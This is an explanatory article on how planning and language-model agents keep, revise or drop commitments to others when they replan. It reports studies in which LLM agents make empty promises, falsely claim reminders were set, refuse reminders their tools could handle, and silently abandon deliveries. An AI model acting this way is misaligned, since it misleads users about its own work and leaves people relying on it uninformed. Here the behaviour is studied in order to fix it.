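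The experiment was easier than real work in some ways. The researchers wrote the first ledger entry themselves, so they did not test whether a model would notice that it had made a promise. The longest episodes had only 29 steps, and the creditor always replied truthfully to the first message. The experiment was harsher than a real office in another way. When an assistant asked a colleague to confirm a claim that something was impossible, the colleague never answered, and some assistants then withheld an action they should have taken. All the conversations were scripted and in English, and the models mostly ran each episode once. The assistants also had nothing to gain by dropping a promise, so the results don't show whether a ledger and a policy would restrain an agent that did, such as a courier offered a better-paid job.

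## How can a planner respect promises when it replans?

A courier with an accurate record of its promises still needs a planner that takes them into account. When the better-paid job arrives at noon, the planner has to decide whether to reconsider the afternoon's plan and, if so, which changes are acceptable.

### When to reconsider a plan

Reconsidering takes time, and an agent that does it constantly gets little else done. *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) tested how persistent an agent should be, using a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid world. Holes appear and vanish at random, and the agent scores points by reaching a hole before it vanishes. A bold agent finishes its current plan before making another, while a cautious agent reconsiders at every opportunity. The experiments compared the agents' scores as the world changed at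 different speeds.

Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents spent time rethinking plans that were still good. Cautious agents tended to do better when the world changed quickly, because they noticed sooner that a hole had vanished or a better one had appeared.

A designer who doesn't know how fast the world will change can let the agent decide when to reconsider its plan as it goes. In *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, Schut and Wooldridge treated thinking as one more action the agent could take. The agent reconsiders only if the expected gain from a better plan exceeds the loss from the time spent thinking. Their agent outperformed agents with fixed policies in Tileworld, although they assumed that it knew the probabilities of different changes.

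Language-model planners face a related choice when they cannot see everything that matters: they can act on a guess or make more model calls to find out. According to *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026), planners that guessed were more efficient when they had relevant prior knowledge or common sense, while those that did not guess usually made far fewer failed attempts.

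In these studies, "commitment" means persistence with a plan, not a promise to someone else. Nobody in Tileworld relies on the agent to fill a hole. Boldness helps an agent keep a promise only while its plan for doing so still works. A bold courier would ignore the offer at noon and deliver the kits, but it would also keep driving towards a closed bridge without warning the clinic.

### Three ways to make a new plan

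*A Theory of Intra-Agent Replanning*, by Talamadupula, Smith and colleagues, describes replanning as a planning problem with extra constraints. When the state or the goals change, the agent needs a plan that fits the new situation and also satisfies constraints left over from the old plan. The three kinds of replanning introduced earlier differ only in these constraints. An agent that starts from scratch has none. One that stays close to the old plan must change as little of it as possible. One that honors commitments must meet the conditions that other parties rely on.

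In one example, a traveler flying from Phoenix to Los Angeles has a long stopover in Las Vegas and tells a friend who lives there. The friend plans to come to the airport. Then a cheaper fare appears. A planner that starts from scratch may book a direct flight. A planner that stays close to the old plan may keep most of the arrangements but still drop the stopover. A planner that honors the commitment to meet the friend can change the airline and every flight, as long as the traveler is in Las Vegas when the friend arrives.

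The usual measure of closeness between two plans, called plan stability, counts the actions that appear in one plan but not the other. It ignores order, so two plans with the same actions in a different order have a distance of zero, even if only one gets the kits to the clinic by 15:00.

Replanning from scratch can change far more than the problem requires. *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several travel planners on 500 accepted itineraries, each disrupted by one cancelled flight, unavailable hotel or closed attraction. One planner used a language model to extract the traveler's requirements and a constraint solver to build a new itinerary, without trying to preserve the old one. Another, IPyHOPPER, used no language model. It reopened only the failed part of the plan and widened the repair if necessary.

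With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the full replanner handled 97.0% of the cases correctly and IPyHOPPER 96.8%, but in the 346 cases that both repaired, the replanner made 6.8 changes on average and IPyHOPPER made 1.0. When two or three things went wrong at once, the replanner succeeded more often (93.0% against 89.0%), but in cases where both succeeded, it averaged 9.1 changes and IPyHOPPER averaged 2.2. The researchers counted changed flights, hotels and activities, not broken promises, but any unnecessary change could drop something that another person was counting on.

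In 125 of the 500 cases, no itinerary could meet the traveler's requirements, and the correct response was to report this. The full replanner did so every time with Gemini, but only 85 times with DeepSeek V4 Flash. An agent that doesn't recognize when its task has become impossible can't warn anyone waiting for the result.

Tewari proposes discouraging unnecessary changes by charging the planner for each one. Suppose a fresh plan is worth 10 more than a repaired plan, after allowing for the effort of making each. The fresh plan changes 24 actions and the repair changes 4. The planner should then keep the repair if each change costs other parties at least:

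10 / (24 − 4) = 0.5

However, a single penalty treats all changes alike, even though the clinic loses an afternoon if the planner drops the delivery and nothing if it only takes a different road.

### Commitments as goals with penalties

Talamadupula and colleagues instead put each commitment into the planning problem as a soft goal, which is a condition that the plan should bring about but may omit at a price. The planner then looks for the plan with the highest net benefit:

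net benefit = rewards for goals achieved − costs of actions − penalties for soft goals missed

The researchers let the planner track the desired condition by adding a marker that becomes true when an action brings it about. The soft goal is for that marker to be true. They can represent closeness to the old plan in the same way, with a marker for each old action that the new plan repeats. The planner can therefore weigh keeping a promise against staying close to the old plan on the same scale.

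This method lets the planner break a commitment at a penalty, because a change in the world may have made the commitment impossible to keep. If every commitment were compulsory, the planner would then find no plan at all. A designer can set larger penalties for commitments that matter more, but the method depends on those numbers, which somebody has to choose.

### Do similar plans keep more promises?

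In *The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning*, three of the same researchers used a simulated warehouse to test whether an agent that changes its plan less will break fewer promises. Forklifts took packages off shelves, and transports carried them to packing stations. Packages could fall off, and vehicles could break down and need a tow truck.

The researchers generated 48 problems, four at each size from 1 to 12 packages. After each disruption, the same planning program made a new plan in three ways: as fast as possible, with as few changes as possible, or with as few broken commitments as possible. The commitments were conditions in the old plan that involved another agent, such as a forklift holding a package or a tow truck towing a vehicle. Each broken commitment carried a penalty of 1.

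Replanning from scratch was orders of magnitude faster than the other methods. The plans that changed least from the old ones generally broke the most commitments, even more than plans made from scratch. As mentioned earlier, the few changed actions may be the ones others depended on. The researchers point out that an unchanged action may also no longer fulfill a commitment because the world has changed.

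This is good evidence against relying on similarity, but it comes from one planning program and one type of warehouse. The researchers also derived the commitments automatically from the old plan, and no agent had promised another anything. A courier that made an explicit promise to the clinic has an easier task, because it already knows which part of its plan the clinic relies on.

### Reusing the same resources

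Sometimes an agent does not know who relies on its plan. Babli, Sapena and Onaindia (2023), in *Plan Commitment*, consider agents that announce some information when they first plan and send nothing afterwards. Their planner, C-TFLAP, tries to protect other agents by reusing the old plan's resources, such as a vehicle or key. They call this plan commitment, although it involves no promise.

In one example, agent A plans to drive a package to a city by van and announces that the van will be there at time 500. Agent B plans to use the van to take the package on to a village that trucks can't reach. A's driver then becomes unavailable, and the van turns out to be in a different village. A's quickest new plan is to use a truck with another driver. The package arrives, but B finds no van and loses 368 units of time. If A has the new driver fetch the van first, A finishes about 88 units later than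 with the truck, and B's plan works.

To prefer such plans, C-TFLAP compares every action in a new plan with the most similar action in the old one:

distance = 1 − (shared features / total features)

Suppose the old action was to load a package into truck 0, with driver 0 at location 0, and the new action is the same except that it uses truck 2. The matching package, driver and location add 1 each, and so does the matching action type, loading. The trucks are different objects of the same type, which adds 0.5, for a sum of 4.5. The two actions have six distinct features between them, counting both trucks, so the distance is 1 − 4.5/6 = 0.25.

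A plan's distance is the average of its actions' distances. In this example, changing the truck throughout a five-action plan gives a distance of 0.27, and changing the driver as well raises it to 0.46. The plan-stability measure is 10 in both cases because it counts the five actions removed and the five added.

A planner that minimized only resource distance could add pointless actions because they resembled those in the old plan. C-TFLAP therefore alternates between two lists of partial plans, one ranked by resource distance and one by length.

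Babli and colleagues compared three methods in 60 randomly generated trials, 20 in each of three simulated settings. After a failure, agent A either replanned from scratch, repaired its plan to maximize stability, or used C-TFLAP. If this caused agent B's plan to fail, B used the same method to recover.

| Setting | Method | Trials in which B's plan failed | Average time A lost | Average time B lost |
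|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | From scratch | 17 | 35 | 416 |
| Deliveries | Plan stability | 16 | 54 | 746 |
| Deliveries | C-TFLAP | 7 | 134 | 95 |
| Planetary rovers | From scratch | 12 | 2 | 14 |
| Planetary rovers | Plan stability | 12 | 2 | 16 |
| Planetary rovers | C-TFLAP | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Robots and locked doors | From scratch | 13 | 20 | 333 |
| Robots and locked doors | Plan stability | 13 | 20 | 333 |
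| Robots and locked doors | C-TFLAP | 0 | 65 | 0 |

With C-TFLAP, A lost some time but B saved much more. The plan-stability repairs protected B no better than replanning from scratch, which is consistent with the warehouse results. When B did not depend on A, however, reusing the same resources could make A's plan longer for no benefit.

The results probably overstate what the resource measure achieves by itself. Each method ran on a different planning program, and B's losses depend partly on how well that program repaired B's plan. With the rovers, B's plan failed equally often under all three methods, so B's smaller loss with C-TFLAP may come partly from better repair. The researchers also designed the settings so that one agent could disrupt the other.

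C-TFLAP treats all resources as equally important because it has no information about which ones matter to anyone. It also sends no message when it has to let another agent down. If the van had been unavailable, B would have discovered this only at time 500, even though A could have told it much earlier.

### Why a penalty does not make the courier speak

At noon, the courier has made a promise and knows whom it would let down by breaking it. Its planner treats the promise as a soft goal with a penalty for missing it. Suppose the clinic's job pays 60, the new job pays 85, either job costs 10 to carry out, and sending a message costs 1.

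| Plan | Net benefit with a penalty of 20 | Net benefit with a penalty of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver the kits | 60 − 10 = 50 | 60 − 10 = 50 |
| Take the new job and tell nobody | 85 − 10 − 20 = 55 | 85 − 10 − 30 = 45 |
| Tell the clinic, then take the new job | 55 − 1 = 54 | 45 − 1 = 44 |

The planner switches jobs if the penalty is 20 but stays with the clinic if it is 30. The threshold is 25, the difference in pay. A later section covers how large such penalties should be.

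Neither penalty makes the courier tell the clinic that it won't deliver. The penalty for not delivering is the same whether or not the clinic knows. Sending a message only lowers the plan's net benefit, however slightly, so the planner leaves it out. Raising the penalty to 30 makes the courier keep its promise at noon only because the new job doesn't pay enough. If another customer offered 95, the courier would switch for a net benefit of 55, again without telling the clinic.

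A designer could add a second penalty for failing to tell the clinic. That would work in this example, but the planner could still choose silence whenever it was worth the price. A compulsory rule is safer. For every live commitment, the plan must either bring about the consequent or contain one of these steps before any action that conflicts with the commitment:

- The creditor, or someone else with the authority to do so, releases the debtor.
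- The creditor accepts new terms, and the plan fulfills those instead.
- The debtor cancels and notifies the creditor.

The step must come first in the new plan if no action conflicts with the commitment, as when the courier takes the afternoon off.

Under this rule, taking the new job silently is not a valid plan. With a penalty of 20, the courier's best remaining choice in the table is to tell the clinic and then switch, for a net benefit of 54. The clinic still loses its delivery, but it learns this at noon.

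The delivery itself should remain a soft goal because events can make it impossible. Sending a message is seldom impossible, so a planner can usually obey a hard rule that requires notice. The designer must decide whether, when the network is down, the courier may take the new job while it keeps trying to send the message.

Since only the clinic can grant a release or new terms, the planner can only plan to ask, wait for the answer and act on it. If the clinic releases the courier without a penalty, the new job is worth 85 − 10 − 1 = 74. If the clinic refuses, the courier can still cancel, and the new job is then worth 85 − 10 − 20 − 2 = 53 after two messages. Asking first is therefore better than cancelling immediately if the chance of a release is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. The rule does not require the courier to ask, but it forbids abandoning the commitment silently, the option that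 made asking look wasteful.

The planner must still know which commitments are in force. If compaction has removed the clinic from the courier's text and no separate record exists, there is nothing to check the new plan against, and a plan that silently drops the clinic passes the rule.

### When a user changes the request

Language-model agents often replan because the user wants something different. *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision* (Chowdhury, 2026) studies which completed work such an agent should keep. An agent that starts again wastes valid results, while one that continues unchanged answers a question the user no longer has.

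Suppose an agent has searched for hotels, filtered them by location and then filtered the remainder by rating. The user then says, "I'd rather be near the airport." If the software prompts the model about each step separately, it may keep the result of the rating filter, because the user said nothing about ratings. But that result is out of date, because the filter ran on hotels in the wrong area. Chowdhury proves that no fixed rule based only on each step's own requirement can always avoid both outdated results and unnecessary work.

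The alternative is to ask the model only once whether the user has added, removed or replaced a requirement. An ordinary program then follows the recorded dependencies between steps and marks each result as "keep", "adjust" or "discard".

Chowdhury compared these approaches on 188 artificial tasks. A score of 0% means the agent saved no more than it would have by starting again, and 100% means it saved as much as possible.

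| Model | Judges each step alone | Also sees whether earlier steps are still valid | Classifies the change once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28% | 52% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4% | 15% | 100% |

GPT-4o also wrongly reused 30 outdated results when it judged each step separately, but none when it classified the change once. On 1,080 travel-planning tasks, the best possible reuse saved 43% compared with starting again. GPT-4o achieved 44% of that saving when it judged each step separately. On a sample with less explicit wording, it achieved 90% of the possible saving by classifying the change once, and misread only the ambiguous remark "that's more than I need".

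Judging steps separately worked well on a third set of tasks, where GPT-4o achieved 98.5% of the possible saving with one wrong answer in 150. The models are old, and newer ones may be better at following dependencies on their own.

The "commitments" in this study are to sub-goals, such as finding a hotel with a good rating, not promises to other parties. The method also excludes actions that an agent can't undo by discarding their results. An agent can discard a list of hotels, but deleting a booking from its plan doesn't cancel the reservation.

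The approach could still help an agent find the promises that a change affects. If the courier's van breaks down, a program could follow the dependencies from the van to every delivery that needs it, instead of asking the model about each customer. Nobody has tested this with promises, and it would work only if the agent had recorded those dependencies.

A promise marked for discarding also needs different treatment from a search result. Suppose the courier's owner says, "Forget the test kits and take the other job." The owner can change the courier's task, but the clinic is the creditor and has not released anyone from the promise. The program may remove the delivery from the plan only after adding a step that settles the commitment with the clinic.

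## How should an agent's goals and promises constrain each other?

A planner makes plans for goals, so a promise affects what an agent does only while the agent has a corresponding goal. If the courier drops its goal of getting the kits to the clinic, its planner stops planning the delivery, even though the courier still owes it. Conversely, if the clinic releases the courier but the goal remains, the courier will drive 40 unwanted kits across town. Some of the models that Wei and colleagues tested made this second mistake when they acknowledged a release and then booked the room anyway.

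Goals and commitments can become inconsistent like this because each has its own life cycle. In the model of Telang and colleagues, dropping a goal does not change the state of any commitment, and cancelling or releasing a commitment does not change the state of any goal. They therefore add "practical rules" that an agent can follow to make the two consistent again.

### The life cycle of a goal

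Telang and colleagues write a goal with three parts:

G(agent, success condition, failure condition)

The two conditions must exclude each other. If the drive to the clinic takes an hour, the courier's goal could be:

G(courier, 40 test kits reach the clinic by 15:00, the van has not left by 14:00)

A goal starts as null and becomes inactive when the agent considers it. The agent can then activate the goal and pursue it, or suspend it and return to it later. The final states are satisfied, failed and terminated (dropped by the agent). A commitment is in force as soon as the debtor makes it, but an agent can consider a goal for as long as it likes, and no other agent can see the goal.

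A private goal can fail before the commitment it serves does. If the van is still at the depot at 14:00, the courier knows it will miss the deadline, but the clinic has no sign of trouble until 15:00. If the courier reacts to the failed goal, it can warn the clinic an hour early.

Each commitment can involve three goals. The courier's end goal is to win the clinic's order, which is why it makes the promise. The clinic's means goal is to confirm the order, so that the courier will owe the kits. The courier's discharge goal is to deliver them. At 10:00 the clinic confirms, which achieves the courier's end goal. Unless the courier now adopts the discharge goal, its planner has no goal that requires doing anything more for the clinic.

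### Rules for the debtor and the creditor

In a shorter, earlier version of the theory, Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith, in *Relating Goal and Commitment Semantics*, wrote each rule as a pair of states followed by an action. These five concern a debtor and its discharge goal:

| Rule | ⟨goal, commitment⟩ → action |
|---|---|
| Deliver | ⟨null, detached⟩ → consider and activate the goal |
| Persist | ⟨failed or terminated, detached⟩ → activate an identical goal |
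| Give up | ⟨failed or terminated, detached⟩ → cancel the commitment |
| Resume | ⟨suspended, detached⟩ → reactivate the goal |
| Abandon | ⟨active, terminated or violated⟩ → terminate the goal |

The researchers call the fourth rule "front burner" and the fifth "abandon means goal". The persist and give up rules both apply when a debtor's goal has failed, so the debtor can either try again or cancel the commitment. The 2019 paper has no separate persist rule because its deliver rule applies whenever a detached commitment lacks a goal.

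The response to a suspended goal depends on the goal. If the courier suspends its end goal at 9:00 because it wants no more orders for now, it also suspends its offer to the clinic under another rule. If it suspends the delivery after the clinic has confirmed, it later resumes the delivery under the resume rule.

The creditor has rules too. A clinic that drops its goal of confirming the order should release the courier, which can then use its van for something else without waiting until 10:00. But none of the creditor's rules in the 2019 paper is triggered by a violation. Telang and colleagues leave penalties to the organization in which the agents deal, such as a marketplace that closes the account of a buyer who doesn't pay. The creditor can still act on its own goals. A clinic that still needs kits can use the "entice" rule, under which an agent makes a promise to get another agent's help:

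C(clinic, second courier, 40 test kits reach the clinic by 15:00, the clinic pays)

*Hierarchical Planning about Goals and Commitments* (Telang, Meneguzzi and Singh, 2013) describes the same response and adds that the creditor may penalize the first agent.

### Replanning with the rules, and without one of them

The courier's day could go as follows:

1. At 8:00 the courier wants the clinic's order and makes its promise under the entice rule. The commitment is conditional.
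2. At 10:00 the clinic confirms. The delivery goal is null and the commitment is detached, so the courier applies deliver. The pair becomes ⟨active, detached⟩.
3. At 11:00 the van breaks down. The planner finds a second van and makes a new plan for the same goal, so the pair doesn't change.
4. At noon the better-paid job arrives. An agent's goals must be consistent with one another, and the courier cannot do both jobs, so it terminates the delivery goal. The pair is now ⟨terminated, detached⟩.
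5. The courier applies give up. It cancels, the clinic receives the message, and the pair becomes ⟨terminated, violated⟩.
6. The clinic still has an active goal of getting kits, so it makes its offer to the second courier.

The breakdown and the job offer both led to replanning, but only the job offer concerned the clinic. A designer can use this difference to have an agent send a notice when it drops the goal behind a promise, but not when it makes a new plan for the same goal.

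Suppose the designer left out the give-up rule. At noon the pair is again ⟨terminated, detached⟩, but the only rule that applies is persist, which would have the courier go back to the delivery it just decided against. Agents may decline to apply a rule, so the courier takes the new job and sends no message. The commitment stays detached until 15:00, when the courier violates it. Leaving out the abandon rule causes the opposite error, in which the courier delivers the kits even though the clinic has released it.

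Telang and colleagues leave decisions between conflicting goals to the agent's other reasoning, such as a planner that weighs penalties, so their rules do not determine which job the courier should choose. They do define when promises conflict. A set of commitments is inconsistent if the antecedents can all be true together but the consequents cannot then all be true. With one van, a promise to the new customer for the same hours would be inconsistent with the promise to the clinic, so a cooperative agent would not make the second promise while the first is in force.

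### What the proofs establish

A goal and a commitment are coherent if their states match. In the earlier paper, this means that both are active, both are on hold, both are satisfied, or both have ended without success. The 2019 definition has twelve conditions, four for each type of goal. One is that enough goals must be active to bring about a detached commitment's consequent. The silent courier breaks this condition from noon until 15:00.

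The earlier paper only conjectured that the rules lead to coherence. The 2019 paper corrects some of the rules and proves that whenever an agent's goals and commitments are incoherent, they later become coherent. The proof depends on several assumptions:

- Every agent uses the rules, and eventually applies a rule that fits its situation.
- Every agent works on its goals and commitments, so that each one eventually reaches a final state. The researchers call this fairness.
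- No end goal cycles, for example by switching forever between active and suspended.
- Messages arrive instantly, so the debtor and creditor always agree on a commitment's state.

The result does not guarantee that anyone keeps a promise. A terminated goal and a violated commitment together count as coherent, so the courier that cancels at noon meets the standard. Telang and colleagues would like to prove in a future article that agents also achieve their end goals, but they would have to assume that the agents are capable and persistent and that their goals are jointly achievable.

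The result also does not rule out silent abandonment, because it sets no time limit for resolving the mismatch. The proof includes the case of a debtor that never applies the deliver rule. Its commitment must eventually leave the detached state, which ends the mismatch. For the silent courier, this happens at 15:00, when the missed deadline changes the commitment from detached to violated. The courier's goals and promises are then coherent again, although the clinic has heard nothing all afternoon. A designer who wants to protect the clinic must therefore require the courier to resolve the mismatch before it does anything that conflicts with the delivery, as under the compulsory notice rule in the previous section.

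### Generating the steps with a planner

Hierarchical task network (HTN) planning lets a planner produce these steps itself. An HTN planner divides a large task into smaller and smaller ones until it reaches actions that an agent can carry out. To divide them, it uses methods, which are recipes the designer provides for breaking down a task under certain conditions.

In their 2013 paper, Telang and colleagues turn each change that an agent can make to a goal or commitment into one of these basic actions. The action for cancelling a commitment looks like this in plain notation:

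cancel(commitment, debtor, creditor)
requires: the commitment is active
adds: the commitment is cancelled
cost: 10

Separate logical rules then determine whether the commitment is violated or terminated. Each practical rule becomes a method, with the states of the goal and the commitment as its condition and the response as its list of tasks. For example, the deliver method applies when the goal is null and the commitment is detached, and its tasks are to consider the goal and then activate it.

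A release costs only 1, so a planner that minimizes cost would rather obtain a release than cancel. But dropping a goal also costs 1. If the planner could choose actions freely, it could save 10 by dropping the delivery goal and leaving the commitment uncancelled. HTN planning offers a remedy, because the planner can use only actions that some method calls for. The courier's designer could allow it to drop a promised delivery only through this method:

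withdraw from delivery → cancel the commitment, drop the goal, refund the clinic

The planner could then never produce a plan that silently drops the goal. The designer would need a similar method for a release, but without the refund.

Refunds require a more expressive notation because the amount depends on what the customer paid. In an example from the 2013 planning formalization by Meneguzzi and colleagues, a merchant promises a refund if the customer returns the goods. The customer owes $100, pays $50 and sends the goods back, and the planner's last step refunds the $50.

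### What researchers built and tested

The 2013 papers used JSHOP2, an existing HTN planner. In one test, a customer wants goods and a merchant wants money. The planner found one plan in which the customer promises to pay on delivery, the merchant sends the goods and the customer pays, and another in which the customer makes the goods itself and the merchant earns bank interest. Telang and colleagues give the total costs as 3 and 40, although the costs listed for the first plan's three steps add up to only 2. Meneguzzi and colleagues built a tool that converts a list of goals and commitments into input for the planner, but a person still has to write the methods specific to each application.

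Meneguzzi, Magnaguagno and colleagues (2018), in *GoCo*, tested a larger case based on breast cancer diagnosis. A patient, physician, radiologist, pathologist and cancer registrar depend on one another for appointments, scans and reports, and some actions may fail. Their planner took 15 minutes to find the best plan for 13 agents with 144 goals and commitments between them, and 30 milliseconds for a simplified version with three agents. Planning time grew exponentially, so this method could probably check a courier's few promises every time the courier replans, but not a whole hospital's.

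The worked examples in these papers end with agents keeping their promises or paying a refund. The planner never cancels or releases a commitment in them, so they provide little evidence about the actions that matter most for preventing silent abandonment.

In *GoCo*, as in the 2013 formalization, a debtor violates a commitment only by cancelling it, so a debtor could avoid a violation by silently failing to act. In one example, a physician promises a diagnosis on condition that the patient does not violate her promises to attend appointments. Under a literal reading of the rule, a patient who calls to cancel a requested appointment loses her claim to the diagnosis, while one who stays away without calling keeps it.

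### Agents that ignore the rules

The main objection to this approach is that nothing makes an agent follow it. The practical rules are optional, so an agent may use none of them even when several apply. The 2013 planner assumes that everyone wants the lowest total cost, but the courier at noon cares about its own pay. In *GoCo*, one agent plans for all the others, who can ignore the plan.

Telang and colleagues deliberately made the rules optional. They contrast their approach with systems in which a controller program blocks forbidden actions, which could make violations impossible but would take away the agents' autonomy. In their account, an agent may be better off breaking a promise and accepting the penalty, which the surrounding organization sets. They describe their work as a way to reason about agents' designs, and a designer can replace the rules and check whether the new ones still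 lead to coherence. The 2013 paper leaves self-interested agents, including those that misreport their costs, to future research.

This is a reasonable answer for an open market, where the clinic has no control over the courier's software. But the rules protect the clinic only if the courier's designer chose to include them. Otherwise, the clinic must rely on penalties. The designer has more control than the clinic and can make some rules compulsory for the courier agent while still letting it decide which jobs to take.

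Ordinary software outside the model could enforce such a rule for a language-model agent. Each time the agent replanned, the software would search for detached commitments with no active goal and block new conflicting work until the agent had dealt with them. The software could find the mismatch at noon, three hours before the clinic could, but it would need accurate lists of both the agent's goals and its commitments.

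Language models can also weaken the protection that fixed methods provide. *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (2026) describes an agent that looks for another plan when its first one fails. The paper suggests adding ChatHTN, a planner that queries ChatGPT for a way to break down a task when no existing method fits. A method generated this way might drop a delivery without cancelling it, so the software would have to check the method against the agent's commitments before using it.

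## What can an agent promise when the future is uncertain?

Rules for handling promises can't help an agent keep a promise that was impossible from the start. Before a courier agent accepts the clinic's order, its designer can check whether the agent has a van and, if so, how likely the van is to arrive by 15:00.

### Promises that the software cannot carry out

The empty commitments that Tang and colleagues describe can be empty for three reasons. The agent may have no way to perform the act, as when it offers to email a summary but has no email tool. It may not be running when the act is due, like the chatbot mentioned earlier that promised a reminder. Or the act may depend on people the agent can't contact, as when it says "A colleague will call you back."

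A chatbot that has a scheduler and says "I'll remind you at 9 am" still has to call the scheduler before its turn ends. Otherwise, the promise is unanchored. Tang and colleagues also counted false claims that the work was already done, such as "Reminder set" when the agent had set none. A checker can find all of these failures from a single reply and a list of the agent's tools.

The researchers tested models on 293 requests that invite a promise, such as to remind the user to pay the rent tomorrow or to remember a shellfish allergy for the next conversation. They used five setups. One had no tools and another had basic ones, such as a clock and a calculator. The other three added a scheduler, a memory or a way to pass work to human staff.

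With no tools and no information about when they would run, four small open models failed in 45.9% of replies: 37.2% contained empty commitments and 8.7% contained false claims. With a scheduler, the failure rate was 14.8%. The models with the scheduler failed to make the tool call for 7.6% of the promises that needed one, not counting replies that mainly asked for a missing detail, such as the time.

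GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, failed in only 4.4% of replies when it had no tools. It usually said it could not do what the user asked, or explained how the user could do it. With a scheduler, it left 1.2% of its promises unanchored. However, it also judged all the replies, including its own.

The 45.9% rate is probably too high, because the checker sometimes labeled a reply as an empty commitment when human readers saw a refusal or a question. The corrected rate is at least 31.5%. The rate also depends heavily on the type of request. Without tools, the small models failed on 82.0% of requests to remember something but on only 18.8% of requests to watch for an event. In chat logs from 2023 and 2024, empty commitments occurred in fewer than one reply in a thousand, because few users asked for anything to happen later.

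The agent's role affected how often it made promises on behalf of others. When the small models played a utility company's support agent without tools, 27.3% of their commitments were promises that a colleague or team would act, compared with 1.3% when they played a general assistant.

Tang and colleagues tried three remedies on the small models:

| Remedy | Failures with no tools | Failures with a scheduler | Change in needless refusals with a scheduler |
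|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 14.8% | – |
| Tell the model when it runs and what it can remember | 25.0% | 14.7% | +1.9 points |
| Also instruct it to call the right tool now or say that it cannot help | 5.3% | 10.4% | +8.8 points |
| Check each reply and have the model rewrite those that fail | 3.4% | 2.3% | +0.8 points |

A needless refusal is one where the agent's tools could have done what the user asked. The instructions led models to decline reminders they could have set. Rewriting did better than the instructions on every measure in the table, although it raised needless refusals by 5.0 points in the setup with a memory. The table probably overstates its benefit, because the same checker that selected replies for rewriting also scored the results. Rewriting can't set a reminder, but it can replace a false promise with an honest statement that no reminder exists, so the user knows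 to set an alarm.

### Promising a policy instead of a result

In *On the Trustworthy Fulfillment of Commitments*, Durfee and Singh argue that an agent controls its actions but not their outcomes, so it should promise only to act in a way that is likely enough to bring about the result. They compare the agent to a physician, who can follow proper standards of care but cannot guarantee a cure.

Stating a probability helps whoever receives the promise to plan. For example, an agent can promise an analysis within two minutes with probability 0.95, or within one minute with probability 0.5. A user who receives the 0.95 promise can prepare to use the analysis, but with the 0.5 promise she should start doing the work herself in case the agent fails.

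Earlier researchers also attached probabilities to commitments, but they treated those probabilities as forecasts, so an agent that changed its plan just changed its forecast. Durfee and Singh instead use the probability to limit which plans the agent may choose.

They state this limit using a Markov decision process, a standard model of making a series of choices under uncertainty. It consists of:

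- the possible states of the world, including a starting state
- the actions available to the agent
- the probability that an action in one state leads to another
- the reward for each action in each state
- the number of steps.

A policy tells the agent what to do in every situation that could arise, and it may tell the agent to choose at random. A probabilistic commitment requires the agent to follow a policy π for which:

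Pr(S_T ∈ Φ | s₀, π) ≥ p

Here s₀ is the starting state, S_T is the state at the deadline T, and Φ is the set of states that count as success. In the courier's case, Φ contains every state in which the clinic has its 40 kits, and T is 15:00. If p is 0.8, the courier must follow a policy that had at least an 80% chance of success at the time of the promise, but it doesn't have to choose the policy most likely to succeed.

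### A courier with two routes

Suppose the courier has promised delivery with p = 0.8. Route A gets the kits to the clinic on time with probability 0.9, and route B with probability 0.7. A shop on route B sometimes has a parcel that would earn the courier extra money. The courier learns at noon whether there is a parcel, which is independent of the traffic.

Always taking route A satisfies the constraint, and always taking route B does not. The courier could also plan to take route B only when the shop has a parcel. If that happens on 40% of days, the probability of success is:

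0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.82

This policy is allowed. If the shop has a parcel on 60% of days, the probability is:

0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.78

This policy is not allowed. The courier can take route B on at most 50% of days, where the probability is exactly 0.8. On the busier schedule, it could still collect some parcels and stay within that limit by turning down one in six at random. Durfee and Singh, with Zhang, Chen and Witwicki, proved in 2016 that such random choices can earn an agent more than any fixed rule that keeps the same promise.

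### Changing the policy along the way

An agent often learns what different actions are worth only after it has started. If it can choose a new policy at any time, requiring the new one to give at least an 80% chance from that point on can be impossible to satisfy. After a tire bursts, for example, the courier may have no policy left that gives an 80% chance.

The 2016 method therefore let an agent switch to any policy that agreed with its past actions and would have met the constraint if followed from the start. *Semantics and algorithms for trustworthy commitment achievement under model uncertainty* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) reports that a dishonest debtor could sometimes exploit this rule.

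Suppose the courier plans to toss a coin and take route B on heads and route A on tails, which gives it exactly a 0.8 chance of delivering on time. The coin lands tails, and the courier switches to the opposite policy, route B on tails and route A on heads, which would also have given a 0.8 chance before the toss. If it switches whenever the coin lands tails, it takes route B every day and delivers on time only 70% of the time.

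The corrected rule prevents this. When the agent replans, the new policy must be at least as likely to succeed from the current state as the old one. After tails, the old policy had a 0.9 chance of success, so the courier must stay on route A. After heads, it had a 0.7 chance, so the courier may take route B. If every revision follows this rule, the overall probability of success never falls below the one promised.

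The rule also requires the courier to plan for the shop's parcel in advance. If its policy was always to take route A and it thinks of switching only when the parcel appears, it must keep its 0.9 chance and stay on route A.

### Finding a good policy

An agent can find its best permitted policy by linear programming, a method for maximizing a total subject to linear constraints. The program chooses x(s, a), the expected number of times that the agent will take action a in state s. Each state includes the time, so the promise adds only one constraint:

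Σ x(s, a) ≥ p

The sum covers every action in every successful state at the deadline.

This becomes harder when the agent learns about its rewards as it goes. It could choose one policy for the average rewards and ignore what it learns, which is fast but wastes opportunities. Planning a response to everything it might learn earns the most, but the number of cases generally grows exponentially with the number of steps. Zhang and colleagues therefore let the agent plan responses for only the next few steps, then replan under the corrected rule as it learns more.

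They tested this with a simulated rover that had to sample valuable rocks and leave the area within 15 steps. The best possible policy would have scored close to 1.5. Looking four steps ahead without replanning scored 0.9, and looking five steps ahead exhausted the computer's memory. Looking only two steps ahead but replanning every two steps scored about 1.3.

### How much should an agent promise?

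In another of their experiments, two agents share a maze. A strong wind holds one of them back until the other walks to a door and closes it. The agent that closes the door gains from the walk in only one of three equally likely cases, and it finds out which case it is in after one step.

| Promise to close the door | Reward of the agent that promises | Reward of the other agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
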